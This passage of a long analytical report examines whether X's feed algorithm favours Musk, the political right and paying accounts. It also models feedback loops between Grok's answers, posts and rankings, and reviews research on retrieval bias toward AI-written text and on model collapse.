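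The May release was more useful. It let people run the search and the ranking together on their own computers, and it added Grox and the advertising software. Ludovico Bessi, who writes a newsletter on machine learning, called it a change from an "open source dump" to a "runnable system". But the trial model's scores are a poor guide to those in a real feed, which come from a different, much larger system.

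The August code shows that people at X still set the weights, the discount for strangers' posts, the bonus for mutual followers and the help for small accounts, even if Phoenix learns everything else.

*What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the August release, lists Phoenix's trained parameters and Grox's prompts among the things X has withheld. Outsiders can now calculate a post's score from the predicted reactions, but they can't reproduce those predictions for a real user without the parameters. They can also read the rules for acting on Grox's labels, but not the instructions Grox follows to assign them. The prompts are the more important omission for judging whether a chatbot's opinions affect the feed, because those opinions could most easily enter through the labelling model.

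### Meta and Google

Meta intends to bring large language models (LLMs) into its feeds too. On its earnings call for the last quarter of 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta was "working on merging LLMs with the recommendation systems" behind Facebook, Instagram, Threads and its advertising, as Bekavac and Mayer report. "Merging" could mean that a language model labels posts, predicts reactions or chooses the posts itself. If Meta starts with a model trained on text and lets it read posts, opinions from that training could influence the ranking. That would not happen with a model trained only on reactions to numbered posts, which is how *x-algo* describes Phoenix.

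Outsiders have a harder time establishing how much Gemini shapes YouTube's recommendations. X is the only major social network that has released parts of its recommender's code, according to Engadget, so outsiders can't trace a video through YouTube, or a post through Instagram, as Bekavac and Mayer did for X. Code might not be enough if a language model labels the posts, because it can give the same post a different label on a second run. Auditors would also need the labels that the company stored when it showed people the posts.

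## Whether X's feed favours its owner and his politics

Code can reveal a rule that favours someone, but a feed can favour people without such a rule, so researchers have recorded what X shows its users. Critics say that X favours Musk's own posts, the political right, and accounts that pay. A rule in the code would be enough to show that X favours paying accounts, at least while the rule ran. To show that X favours Musk, researchers need evidence that his posts reach more people than equally popular posts by others. To show that it favours the right, they have to compare what the same people see with and without ranking.

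### Musk's own posts in 2023

During the Super Bowl on February 12, 2023, Musk posted in support of the Philadelphia Eagles, and a similar post by President Biden did better. Musk then reportedly assigned about 80 engineers to boost his posts. Graham and Andrejevic (2024), two Australian media researchers, recount the episode and add that Musk seemed to confirm it with a picture of a woman labelled "Elon's tweets" force-feeding another labelled "Twitter". The picture is a joke and doesn't show what the engineers changed.

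Better evidence comes from Smitha Milli and colleagues, who happened to be recording feeds that month. Between February 11 and 27, they collected the ranked and chronological feeds of 806 Americans at the same moments. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the feeds of 376 of them, half on the left and half on the right. Musk's posts appeared in 94 of the chronological feeds and 179 of the ranked ones, so ranking raised his reach from 25 to 48 percent of the group. Biden's presidential account had the second-widest reach in both feeds, but ranking lowered it from 74 people to 68.

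Comparing two feeds for the same person at the same moment rules out some explanations, such as Musk posting more that week. It doesn't show that he got a special boost, because the ranked feed also brings in posts from strangers and prefers posts that get many reactions, and more participants followed Musk than anyone else. Recording began only a day before the game, so there is almost no data from before the reported boost for comparison. The feed also didn't favour every account linked to Musk, since SpaceX's lost 23 people, as many as CNN's.

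Efstratiou and colleagues also found that an account Musk had replied to or reposted gained about 1.5 more people out of 376 than one he had ignored, after adjusting for followers, posting style and other traits. Musk may have picked accounts that were already rising, so his attention may not have caused the gain.

The code that Twitter published on March 31, 2023 had flags for whether a post was by Musk and whether a user was a Democrat or a Republican. Wiedemann, the computational social scientist quoted by Leibniz-HBI, says earlier versions of the code openly revealed a preference for Musk's posts. Efstratiou and colleagues think the flags were probably for testing and monitoring. This is the safer reading because a flag only lets software count a group of posts separately, and boosting those posts would take additional code that changes their score. Still, a company that counts views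 of its owner's posts after every experiment can drop changes that reduce them, and his posts would then gain views over time without anyone writing code to boost them.

### The jump of July 2024

Musk endorsed Donald Trump on July 13, 2024, shortly after a gunman tried to kill Trump. Graham and Andrejevic found that engagement with Musk's posts jumped at that point. They compared his account from January 1 to October 25 with those of other prominent political figures, including Tucker Carlson and Bernie Sanders.

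| Measure | Musk | Other accounts | Musk's growth relative to theirs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Views | +138% | +57% | 1.52 times |
| Reposts | +238% | +152% | 1.34 times |
| Likes | +186% | +130% | 1.24 times |

As Iyer (2024), in *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X*, explains, they first used a running total of deviations from the past average to find the date of the break. Then they calculated a difference in differences:

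extra gain = (Musk after − Musk before) − (others after − others before)

This put Musk's extra gain at about 6.4 million views.

The subtraction removes anything that lifted every account equally, such as a heated campaign. It leaves anything that lifted Musk's account more than the others, and a change to the algorithm is only one possible cause. Musk had just endorsed a presidential candidate on the day of an assassination attempt, which would have drawn readers under any algorithm. Pixel Envy's blog post *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election* says the paper doesn't mention the attempt, and also objects that the paper covers only ten accounts.

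Musk's reposts per view rose by about 42 percent (3.38 ÷ 2.38 = 1.42). They should have fallen if X had only pushed his posts at people with no interest in them, so much of the new interest was real. But reposts per view rose more for the other accounts, by about 61 percent. X may have boosted Musk's posts on top of that real interest, or more people may have viewed them out of curiosity without reposting them. Distinguishing between these explanations would require X's records of how often it showed his posts to people who didn't follow him and how those posts had scored.

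That October, Fortune (2024) ran 12 test accounts, and Musk's posts appeared in the For You feed of every one within two sessions. After Fortune clicked "not interested in Elon Musk" on one account, the number of his posts more than doubled. Two former Twitter employees told the magazine there was effectively "no chance" that the feed was showing so much from one person organically. Popularity could explain why his posts first appeared, since Musk has more followers than anyone else on X and a test account gives the software little other information to use. It doesn't explain the increase after the click, but that happened on one account, and a broken button would be enough to produce it.

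### The lean to the right before and after the takeover

Twitter's ranking already favoured the right when Musk bought the company. In 2022 Twitter's researchers and outside academics, led by Ferenc Huszár, published an experiment with about two million users. Ranking helped right-leaning politicians and news sources more than left-leaning ones, though there was no sign that it favoured the extremes. Graham notes that the mainstream right gained more than the left in six of the seven countries studied. A rightward lean on X today therefore doesn't prove that Musk caused it. Someone would have to show that the lean has grown since he bought the company, using the same measure before and after.

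In the feeds from February 2023, right-leaning accounts again gained from ranking and left-leaning ones lost, whether the reader was a Democrat, a Republican or an independent. When Efstratiou and colleagues adjusted for how agitating each account's posts were, whether Musk had interacted with the account, and whether it had a verification badge, the gain for right-leaning accounts disappeared. They conclude that the algorithm probably rewarded how these accounts behaved rather than their politics as such.

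That conclusion needs two qualifications. Left-leaning accounts still lost reach compared with neutral ones after the same adjustments, so part of the gap between left and right remained. Adjusting for Musk's attention also leaves out one way an owner's politics could affect the feed. He had interacted with 99 of the right-leaning accounts in the analysis, about twice the 48 expected if his interactions had been spread evenly. If his attention increased an account's reach, his choice of which accounts to interact with favoured the right, even if the algorithm itself was politically neutral.

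### Switching the algorithm on and off

Unlike a comparison of feeds, an experiment can test whether the feed changes what people think. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recruited American X users through the polling company YouGov in July 2023 for *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They randomly assigned each person to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to keep to it for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

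At the start, 76 percent of participants were using the ranked feed, which is X's default, and 24 percent were using the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure the separate effects of turning the algorithm on and turning it off. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between people told to switch feeds and those told to stay on the same one.

| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
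| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calls the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of turning the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of turning it off are. On an index of every question about policy and current events, turning it on moved people 0.12 standard deviations to the right (95 percent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). That shift would take someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Turning it off moved people by 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero, while a full reversal would have produced about −0.12. A small sample can't explain the missing reversal,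 because the comparison for turning it off had 3,759 people and the one for turning it on had only 1,206. Neither change affected people's party loyalty or their dislike of the other party.

Gauthier and colleagues trace the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. With the algorithm on, people began to follow conservative activists, whose posts then also appeared in their chronological feeds. By the end of the study, the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on held 60 percent more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who never did. This could also explain why a large 2020 study of Facebook and Instagram, which only turned ranking off, found no effect on political attitudes.

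People who had chosen the chronological feed, though, were older, had more education and used X more for hard news. Reweighting the sample to correct for such traits didn't change the result, but the two groups may differ in ways the survey missed, such as how much they want to control what they read.

A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. Conservative posts were about 20 percent more common in the ranked feed, and liberal posts 3 percent more common. Posts from news organisations were 58 percent less common. This fits the February data, in which the Associated Press, the New York Times and the BBC were among the biggest losers.

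Yet the ranked feed raised the share of posts from liberal activists by 3.1 percentage points, slightly more than the 2.8 points for conservative activists. Only the conservative activists gained followers as a result. The rightward shift therefore depended on how people responded as well as on what X showed them. The shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats' views barely moving, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

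The experiment is good evidence that X's feed moved some users' opinions to the right in the summer of 2023. It does not show whether anyone at X intended that, and it took place about a year before Musk endorsed Trump.

### Test accounts in the 2024 election

Researchers can also create accounts of their own, which lets them decide a user's politics in advance. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, ran 1,120 accounts on X from November 5 to 28, 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o controlled them, playing 14 characters whose ages, backgrounds and politics came from census and survey data. For each post, the model chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. Every account browsed both feeds, and the researchers calculated

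amplification = (share in For You ÷ share in Following − 1) × 100%

Right-leaning posts made up 14.9 percent of the Following feed, and the ranked feed amplified them by 23.3 percent, to about 18.4 percent of the posts shown to the accounts. The figure for left-leaning posts was −6.1 percent, not significantly different from zero.

| Type of post | Amplification for left-leaning accounts | Amplification for right-leaning accounts |
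| --- | --- | --- |
| Right-leaning | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | −1.4% (not significant) | −17.0% |
| Toxic | +80.3% | −4.0% (not significant) |

The feed amplified right-leaning posts by about the same amount for left-leaning and right-leaning accounts. If it had simply given people more of what they agree with, it would have amplified left-leaning posts for the left-leaning accounts. However, the accounts were all new, and X may treat established users differently. The accounts were also active in the weeks when Trump's victory was the main political news.

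Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024), in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, used 120 test accounts in the same election season and got a partly different result. Left- and right-leaning accounts both saw more from their own side and less from the other, while new accounts that had not yet shown a preference got a right-leaning feed. Both audits found that the default feed leaned right, but they differ on what X shows users who have revealed their politics.

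Graham and Andrejevic's party comparison is weaker evidence. After mid-July 2024, the five Republican-leaning accounts they studied gained about 952,000 more views than the Democratic-leaning ones, but the two groups did not differ significantly in reposts. Pixel Envy points out that the Democrats were politicians and party leaders, while the Republicans were commentators plus Donald Trump Jr. Commentators post for attention more than officeholders do, so the gap in views could have arisen for reasons unrelated to party.

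Some conservatives see the opposite bias. *Can’t Blame Jack Dorsey This Time* (Schneider, 2025), an article on the conservative site NewsBusters, asserts that X still boosts Democrats in Congress and holds back Republicans. That could be true of Congress but not of the whole feed. In the February 2023 data, official government accounts lost reach under ranking, and many of the biggest gains went to right-leaning influencers, so a count limited to members of Congress would miss many of the accounts that benefited most.

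### Why the right could gain without a rule in its favour

The most likely alternative to deliberate favour is that X promotes whatever gets reactions. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) describes research by Ziv Epstein of Stanford and colleagues, who recorded the feeds of 715 American users in September and October 2024 and surveyed their values. The ranked feed tended to amplify posts that clashed with users' stated values. Replies made up 6.8 percent of users' interactions but seemed to have an outsized effect on what X showed next. Democrats in particular replied to posts that clashed with their values, so a Democrat who argues with a post about immigration may get more posts like it.

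This explanation only partly fits the extra toxic posts that Morosini and colleagues found in left-leaning feeds. The study's accounts could not reply to anything, so their own angry replies can't have caused the pattern. Other people's replies could have caused it if X's model learned from them that such posts draw reactions from users on the left.

Liberals were much more likely than others to leave X after Musk's takeover, according to a study that King's College London summarises. If the people who remain react more to conservative posts, a model trained on their reactions will rank those posts higher. The departures could have added to the lean that Huszár's team found before the takeover, but they can't explain that earlier lean.

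News events raise one side's reach for a while, as the attempt on Trump's life probably did. They explain a sudden jump better than they explain a lean that researchers found in 2022, 2023 and 2024.

To separate political favour from the pursuit of reactions, an auditor with access to X's system could compare posts that had earned the same score, s, from predicted reactions alone:

favour = P(shown | right-leaning, s) − P(shown | left-leaning, s)

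If X showed equal shares of right-leaning and left-leaning posts at every score, it would be passing on its users' reactions. If it instead showed 30 percent of right-leaning posts at some score and 20 percent of left-leaning ones, something other than predicted reactions would be giving right-leaning posts a 10-percentage-point advantage. Outsiders can't run this test because X withholds the ranking model's parameters. Even if the shares were equal, Musk would bear some responsibility, because his company decides how much an angry reply counts.

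### Paying accounts

X's 2023 code favoured paying accounts, multiplying their posts' scores by 4 for followers and by 2 for everyone else. Bekavac and Mayer found two more advantages in the same code. Posts could usually reach strangers only if someone in the reader's network had liked the post or followed the author, but paying authors were exempt from this condition. Authors eligible to sell subscriptions also got smaller multipliers of 1.1 and 1.3.

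It is less clear how much the multipliers increased paying accounts' reach. In February 2023, a month before Twitter published the code, Efstratiou and colleagues found no significant difference between how much paying accounts and accounts with no badge gained from ranking. Twitter may have added the multipliers after that, or paying accounts' posts may have drawn so few reactions that the multipliers only made up for it.

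Any benefit from paying would have gone somewhat more to the right than to the left. In the February data, 31 percent of right-leaning accounts paid for a badge, compared with 23 percent of left-leaning ones, so a rule based only on payment can still favour one political side.

By September 2025 X had dropped the multipliers, though the badge could still affect scores through the ranking model. A recommendation service used by X's push notifications still put paying authors first by default. The code also passed the reader's subscription status to the system that sets ranking parameters, so X could rank posts differently for paying readers, but whether it does is unknown.

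### How old the evidence is

All the feed recordings described here were made between February 2023 and November 2024. X began moving to a Grok-based ranking system in October 2025 and started ranking the Following feed that November, according to dates in the references of *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026). So these results describe earlier versions of the feed. The change to Following also undermines the usual comparison between the two tabs, because both may now be ranked.

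X has since changed the part of the system that Epstein's team blamed. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said in a post on X quoted by 404 Media that angry replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait", and that in July 2026 the company gave predicted replies a "15x boost" on friends' posts. Bier said this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The August weights of 5 and 20 show an increase of 15 points, which is fourfold rather than fifteenfold.

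The change makes it possible to test the engagement explanation. If angry replies produced most of the right's advantage, researchers who set up new test accounts like those of Morosini and colleagues should find a much smaller advantage than in 2024, provided their baseline is a feed that is still chronological. An advantage of the same size would mean that the cause is instead the people who remain on X, other reactions that the model rewards, or a preference that X has not disclosed.

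## How answers, posts and rankings feed back into one another

X's ranking influences which posts people react to, Grok draws on posts when it answers, and its public answers become posts too. These links can form a feedback loop, in which a system's output changes its own later input. Depending on how strong the links are, the loop may double an owner's influence on Grok's answers or add almost nothing to it.

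### A small model of the loop

For a single subject, such as immigration, p is the average lean of X posts in a given week, and a is the average lean of Grok's answers that week. Both are deviations from a neutral baseline, so zero means no lean.

a = αp + b

p′ = βa + γp

In the first equation, α is the fraction of the posts' lean that passes into Grok's answers through live search or training, and b is a constant push from the owner, such as a line in the system prompt. The second equation gives p′, the lean of the following week's posts. β is how strongly the answers add to that lean as people read and repeat them. γ is the fraction of this week's lean that carries over through the feed, reposts and people's choice of accounts.

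If the posts' lean eventually stops changing, then p′ = p, which makes p equal to βa / (1 − γ). Putting that into the first equation gives the long-run answer:

a* = b(1 − γ) / (1 − γ − αβ)

To see when the lean stops changing, put the first equation into the second:

p′ = (γ + αβ)p + βb

Each week's lean is γ + αβ times the previous week's, plus a fixed amount. If γ + αβ is below 1, the lean settles. If it is 1 or more, the lean grows without limit. The table uses illustrative numbers, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.6.

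| β | γ + αβ | Long-run answer | Time for half the posts' lean to fade once the push stops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 0.61 | 1.026b | 1.4 weeks |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 2b | 3.1 weeks |
| 0.8 | 1 | None: the answer gains 0.4b every week | It never fades |

At β = 0.02, the loop adds about 2.6 percent to the owner's push. At β = 0.4, the loop eventually doubles the push, because half of any lean in the answers eventually returns to them through posts, then half of that half, and so on (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2). At this setting, answers lean by b in the first week, 1.2b in the second, 1.36b in the third and about 1.9b in the eleventh.

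The loop can be strong even when β is small, because its strength depends on how αβ compares with 1 − γ, the fraction of the lean that fades each week. If only 2 percent fades (γ = 0.98), a β of 0.02 is enough to double the push.

The owner can also push on the feed directly, for instance by favouring house voices. Adding a constant c to the second equation changes the long-run answer to

a* = (b(1 − γ) + αc) / (1 − γ − αβ)

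With β at zero, α at 0.5 and γ at 0.6, this comes to b + 1.25c. So a push on the feed reaches Grok's answers at more than full strength, even if nobody reads Grok's replies. For an owner whose chatbot has little effect on what people post, changing the feed may be the better way to influence the chatbot's answers.

The model makes every effect proportional, but real posts can't lean without limit, so "no steady state" means that something outside the model has to stop the growth. It leaves out news events and rival platforms, and it uses one average for everybody, although X personalises its feed. It also ignores the owner's reactions. Musk has promised to fix answers he disliked, so b is not constant. β could be negative if people argue against what Grok tells them. The loop would then weaken the push, and at β = −0.4 the answer would settle at 0.67b.

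### How far Grok's public replies travel

Studies of Grok's replies on X have measured their reach and use, which limit how large β can plausibly be. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) analysed 169,137 exchanges from March 7 to May 28, 2025, the first months after X added the reply bot. The median reply had 44 impressions and no likes, reposts or replies. People usually called Grok into a thread about five hours after it started, when many readers had presumably moved on.

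In the same data, 76.8 percent of users asked Grok only once. That figure probably overstates one-time use, because the researchers had a sample of exchanges rather than each person's full history. If the sample caught one request in 20, users who had asked ten times and appeared in it would appear exactly once 79 percent of the time. A group of regular users could therefore produce a similar figure.

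Mei, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) report later figures in *Grok in the Wild*, covering August 15 to November 17, 2025. They rechecked 35,375 English-language replies 48 hours after first collecting them and found a median of 20 views and a mean of 147. The posts that opened the same threads had a median of 39,304 views. The fall in median reply views from 44 to 20 may not be a real decline, since Bobek and colleagues included other languages and may have counted views at a different time after posting.

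Grok wrote about 13,000 replies an hour in that period, or 314,000 a day. That is 0.09 percent of the 350 million daily posts that SpaceX later reported. At 147 views each, the replies would get about 46 million views a day. If those views were spread evenly over the 550 million people who use X or Grok in a month, each person would see one Grok reply every 12 days, on any subject. The estimate is rough because it combines figures from different dates and applies the English average to every language.

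Some of Grok's replies are also very popular, despite the low average. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GROKSET*, assembled 182,707 threads with about 1.1 million posts from March to early October 2025. Grok's posts in that dataset averaged 38.8 likes, about 50 times the average that Mei and colleagues found. The difference is probably due to sampling, since Migliarini and colleagues acknowledge that their method may favour busy or controversial threads. Within a thread, Grok's posts got 8.3 percent fewer likes and 37.5 percent fewer responses than people's replies. They got slightly more quotes, 0.68 on average against 0.55, though the margins of error overlap. Quotes matter more to the feedback loop than likes because they put the answer in front of a new audience.

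The newest data on use come from *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026). Wack and Warren collected a 10 percent sample of requests such as "is this true" from January and February 2026. The sample contained 47,899 requests, so the full number would be around 8,000 a day. The median reply arrived in 59 seconds, compared with 2.7 minutes in the spring of 2025. Wack and Warren didn't record views, so the best figures for reach are now a year old. Since then, X has limited Grok's replies at busy times to Premium subscribers, who numbered about 4.4 million according to Social Media Today. That should lower β when demand is highest, which is often when a story is breaking and people have few other sources.

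Musk and xAI have been able to raise Grok's use quickly. In the last week of August 2025, after Grok's account posted a marketing video that got more than 78 million views, people sent Grok 7.1 million requests, compared with about 3.9 million in an average week. Mei and colleagues can't be certain that the video caused the increase. A much bigger jump came at the end of that year, after Musk shared a Grok-generated image of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days, The New York Times (2026) reported. The bikini images were not political claims, but the episode suggests that Grok's share of what appears on X can change quickly.

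### What view counts miss

People also pass on Grok's answers in their own words. In 18.9 percent of the exchanges that Mei and colleagues classified, the user wanted support for an argument, and some users quoted earlier Grok posts instead of asking again. Others ask Grok in a private chat and then post what they learned. View counts for Grok's replies don't capture any of this.

Many requests ask about an existing post. Indicator, a news site that covers online deception, reports that "@grok is this true?" was the most common message to Grok in the six months after the bot joined X. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 English fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025, 7.6 percent of all interactions with the two bots. Of the posts in Wack and Warren's data on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4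 percent true. A verdict can contribute to the feedback loop even if nobody repeats it, because people may repost a claim that Grok has confirmed and drop one that it has rejected.

Wrong verdicts don't necessarily create a lean. On 188 posts, Grok 3 agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3 percent of the time, according to Wack and Warren's account of a later version of the work by Renault and colleagues. If Grok's mistakes fall evenly on both sides, they largely cancel out in p, and only a consistent lean in the mistakes gets fed back.

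Low view counts also matter less for search than for persuasion, because Grok's search can retrieve a reply that only 20 people saw. If hundreds of people have asked Grok whether a viral post is true, Grok may have written a large share of the replies that match a search about the post, even though it writes less than a thousandth of what is on X.

Bobek and colleagues tested whether Grok's replies feed into Community Notes, the short corrections that X users write and rate. Posts that drew more requests to Grok were not significantly more likely to get a request for a note or a note that raters found helpful. Note writers therefore don't seem to choose posts because users have asked Grok about them. But the test counted notes without comparing their wording with Grok's answers, so it could not detect whether writers copied Grok's verdicts.

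Researchers could run a better test by comparing what people posted on a subject after Grok answered them with what they posted after it didn't. Grok answered only 62 percent of the requests in Mei and colleagues' study, which leaves many unanswered requests for comparison, and outsiders can collect some of the data. Paying users have had looser limits than others, so researchers should compare answered and unanswered requests from the same person, made at similar times. X itself could run a more reliable test by withholding replies at random.

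### Rough values for β

For one subject, β has a part that comes from Grok's own posts and a part that comes from people:

β = s + (1 − s) × r × k

Here, s is the share of posts on the subject that Grok writes, r is the share of other posts whose authors have read a Grok answer on the subject that week, and k is how far those posts move towards the answer.

On a big subject like immigration, s might be 0.001. If r is 0.05, which is generous given the view counts, and k is 0.2, then β is about 0.011. With the earlier values of α and γ, the loop adds 1.4 percent to the owner's push. On a subject that hardly anyone discusses except by asking Grok, s might be 0.1, r 0.6 and k 0.5, which makes β 0.37, and the loop adds 86 percent. These values are guesses, but they explain why the loop on one platform can be negligible for immigration and strong for Grok's surname, where Grok drew its next answer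 from jokes about its earlier replies.

Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot measured nearly one full cycle of the loop in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2025). People judged whether sets of faces looked more happy or more sad on average, and called about 53 percent of the sets sad when the correct figure was 50. An AI trained on those judgements called about 65 percent sad. New participants who saw the AI's answers went from calling about 50 percent sad to about 56 percent. In terms of the model, the AI turned a 3-point lean into 15 points (α = 5) and people adopted about 6 of those 15 (β = 0.4), so one cycle doubled the lean from about 3 points to 6.

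Neither value applies directly to X. The participants saw AI answers repeatedly, on a task where they had only glimpsed the faces and had no position to defend. Few people on X read Grok that often, and many have firm opinions on the subjects they ask about. The finding that α was above 1 applies more readily. A model that has to give one answer can turn a slight majority in its data into a much larger one in its output, so α = 0.5 may be too low for one-word answers.

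### How ranking prolongs a lean

Recommender systems can produce a feedback loop without a chatbot, because they learn from reactions to the posts they show. Allison Chaney, Brandon Stewart and Barbara Engelhardt simulated this in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2018). Users with fixed tastes chose from what a recommender offered, and the recommender then learned from their choices. The researchers compared what pairs of users had consumed using Jaccard similarity, which Grossman and colleagues later used for citations. Users' choices became more alike than their tastes justified, and users didn't get things they liked more as a result.

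Because tastes never changed in that simulation, it could not show whether a recommender changes people. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019), by Ray Jiang and colleagues at DeepMind, modeled tastes that do change. A user's interest in an item rose when the user clicked on it and fell when the user saw it but ignored it. The researchers called the system degenerate if interests moved arbitrarily far from where they began, which corresponds to having no steady state. The best remedies they found were to keep showing some items at random and to keep enlarging the pool of items at a steady rate or faster.

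X has a version of both remedies, since new posts arrive constantly and its code boosts little-seen posts by small accounts. But a larger pool helps only if the new items differ from the old ones. If a growing share of new posts repeats earlier posts or Grok's answers, the larger pool adds little variety.

A single post can't sustain a lean for long, since X's 2025 code dropped posts older than 48 hours. Follows last much longer, and Gauthier and colleagues use this to explain why switching off the ranked feed did not move opinions back. This persistence roughly corresponds to a γ close to 1, at least for people who rarely unfollow anyone, so the worked example's 0.6 would be too low for them.

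This part of the loop works the same way for any platform with a recommender, whether or not its owner has a chatbot. A company that owns both can also adjust γ and b together. In 2026, X raised the weight on replies between friends. This kind of change affects which posts get carried forward, and the same company also writes Grok's prompt.

### AI-written text in search results

The model's α assumes that Grok's search gives all posts an equal chance, but search software may rank text written by a language model higher. Sunhao Dai and colleagues tested this in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (2024). They had language models rewrite human passages while keeping the meaning, put both versions in the same collection and searched it. Search systems based on neural networks tended to rank the rewritten passages higher, while older systems that match words tended to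 favour the human versions.

*Perplexity Trap*, a 2025 follow-up by Haoyu Wang and colleagues, traced neural search systems' preference for AI-written text to its predictability. Perplexity is the exponential of the average −log P per token, so it is low when a model assigns high probability to the words in a text. AI-written text usually has low perplexity because a model generated it. The search systems rated low-perplexity text as more relevant, and their preference for AI-written text shrank when the researchers corrected for perplexity.

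The bias grows when answers go back into the collection being searched. Xiaoyang Chen and colleagues simulated this in *Spiral of Silence* (2024), where a model answered questions from search results and the researchers added its answers to the texts for the next round. AI-written text gradually displaced human text at the top of the results. Allaham and Diakopoulos' count of AI-written pages among the sources of real AI products is consistent with this result, but it can't show that ranking was the cause, because the web also has more AI text than before.

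Whether this applies to Grok depends on software that SpaceX hasn't described. If Grok's search of X matches keywords, the preference may be absent or reversed. If it uses neural networks that process the text, Grok's old replies would have an advantage over an eyewitness's hurried, misspelled post. SpaceX could leave Grok's posts out of the results, but it would have to guess which other posts people had copied from Grok.

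### Training on the model's own output

Posts can also reach later models through training. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues studied an extreme case in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a replacement for that text, tuned the next model on the replacement and repeated the process. The later models got worse, and by the ninth, a passage that began with medieval church architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits. When the researchers kept 10 percent of the original text in every round, quality fell much less.

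When models learn from posts that earlier models wrote, rare content tends to disappear first. Suppose one post in 1,000 expresses an unusual view, and each new model learns from 1,000 posts that the last one produced. The chance that none of those posts contains the view is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 percent. Once the view is missing, no later model can learn it from that data, so a minority opinion could disappear from a model even if no one tried to suppress it.

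Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected that developers don't throw away their old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), they compared replacing the data in each round with accumulating it, so that human text stayed in and model output joined it. In a simple statistical model, the error after n rounds of replacement is proportional to n. With accumulation it is proportional to

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

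which never exceeds 1.65. Experiments with small language models, image models and models of molecules gave the same pattern, with errors that grew under replacement and stayed bounded under accumulation.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2025), by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues, reached a more pessimistic conclusion, that even one synthetic example in 1,000 can be harmful. Gerstgrasser and colleagues had asked whether errors grow without limit over many rounds. Dohmatob and colleagues asked whether more data keeps improving a model when a fixed share of it is synthetic and slightly inaccurate, and found that the improvement stops. The two findings can both be true, because a model can stop improving without its errors growing without limit.

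The reassuring result is weaker when an owner pushes every version in the same direction, because a constant push doesn't cancel out the way random errors in successive models partly do. Neither paper covers this case. Suppose each model reproduces the average lean of its training data and the owner then adds a further lean of b. The table gives the lean of the model's output under three ways of handling data, again with illustrative numbers.

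| Training data | 1st model | 2nd model | 3rd model | 10th model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the previous model's output | b | 2b | 3b | 10b |
| The original human text plus an equal batch from every earlier model | b | 1.5b | 1.83b | 2.93b |
| 90% fresh human text, 10% from the previous model | b | 1.1b | 1.11b | 1.11b |

In the middle row, keeping the human text slows the growth but doesn't stop it, because the human share shrinks with every batch. Fresh human text does stop the growth, and a platform with hundreds of millions of posts a day is a good source of it, as long as the people writing those posts haven't adopted the model's lean. If they have, the last row understates the lean, and labeling Grok's own posts wouldn't reveal it.

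Grok's replies on X are probably a minor part of this feedback. They make up less than 0.1 percent of posts, so they would be a trivial share of a training set even if nobody filtered them. Text that xAI generates with Grok specifically for training could be a much larger share.

There is still little evidence from real use. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Tianyi Qiu and colleagues examined logs of conversations with OpenAI's GPT models and found that the variety of ideas dropped suddenly after new versions came out and stayed lower. They read this as consistent with a loop in which models learn people's beliefs, repeat them and entrench them. A new version may also attract different users or different tasks, which could reduce variety by itself. Grok's public replies would allow a cleaner test, since researchers can see what the same people posted before and after xAI released a model,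 including people who never asked Grok anything.

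## How much advantage a platform's data gives its owner's model

When Musk presented Grok in November 2023, he called its real-time access to X "a massive advantage over other models" (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk touts ‘real-time access to X’ as ‘massive advantage’*). SpaceX now tells investors much the same. But a platform holds four kinds of data, which differ in what they improve, how easily a rival can get them and how long they stay useful.

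| Asset | What it improves most | Can rivals get it? | How fast it loses value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Archive of posts | Knowledge of slang, public figures and past arguments | Partly, from old copies and other sites | Over years |
| Fresh posts | Answers about the last few hours | Similar reports appear elsewhere, usually later | Within hours or days |
| Records of reactions | The feed, and the choice of training text | Totals are visible, individual histories are not | Days for a story, months for a person's tastes |
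| Conversations with the model | Following requests and personalising answers | Yes, by running a popular chatbot | Probably months, as models and habits change |

A platform's archive of posts is the easiest part of its data to copy. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025) used a million posts from a collection that anyone can download for a training experiment. These copies slowly go out of date. For *TimeLMs* (2022), Daniel Loureiro and colleagues trained models on tweets up to successive dates, and the older models were worse at predicting new tweets.

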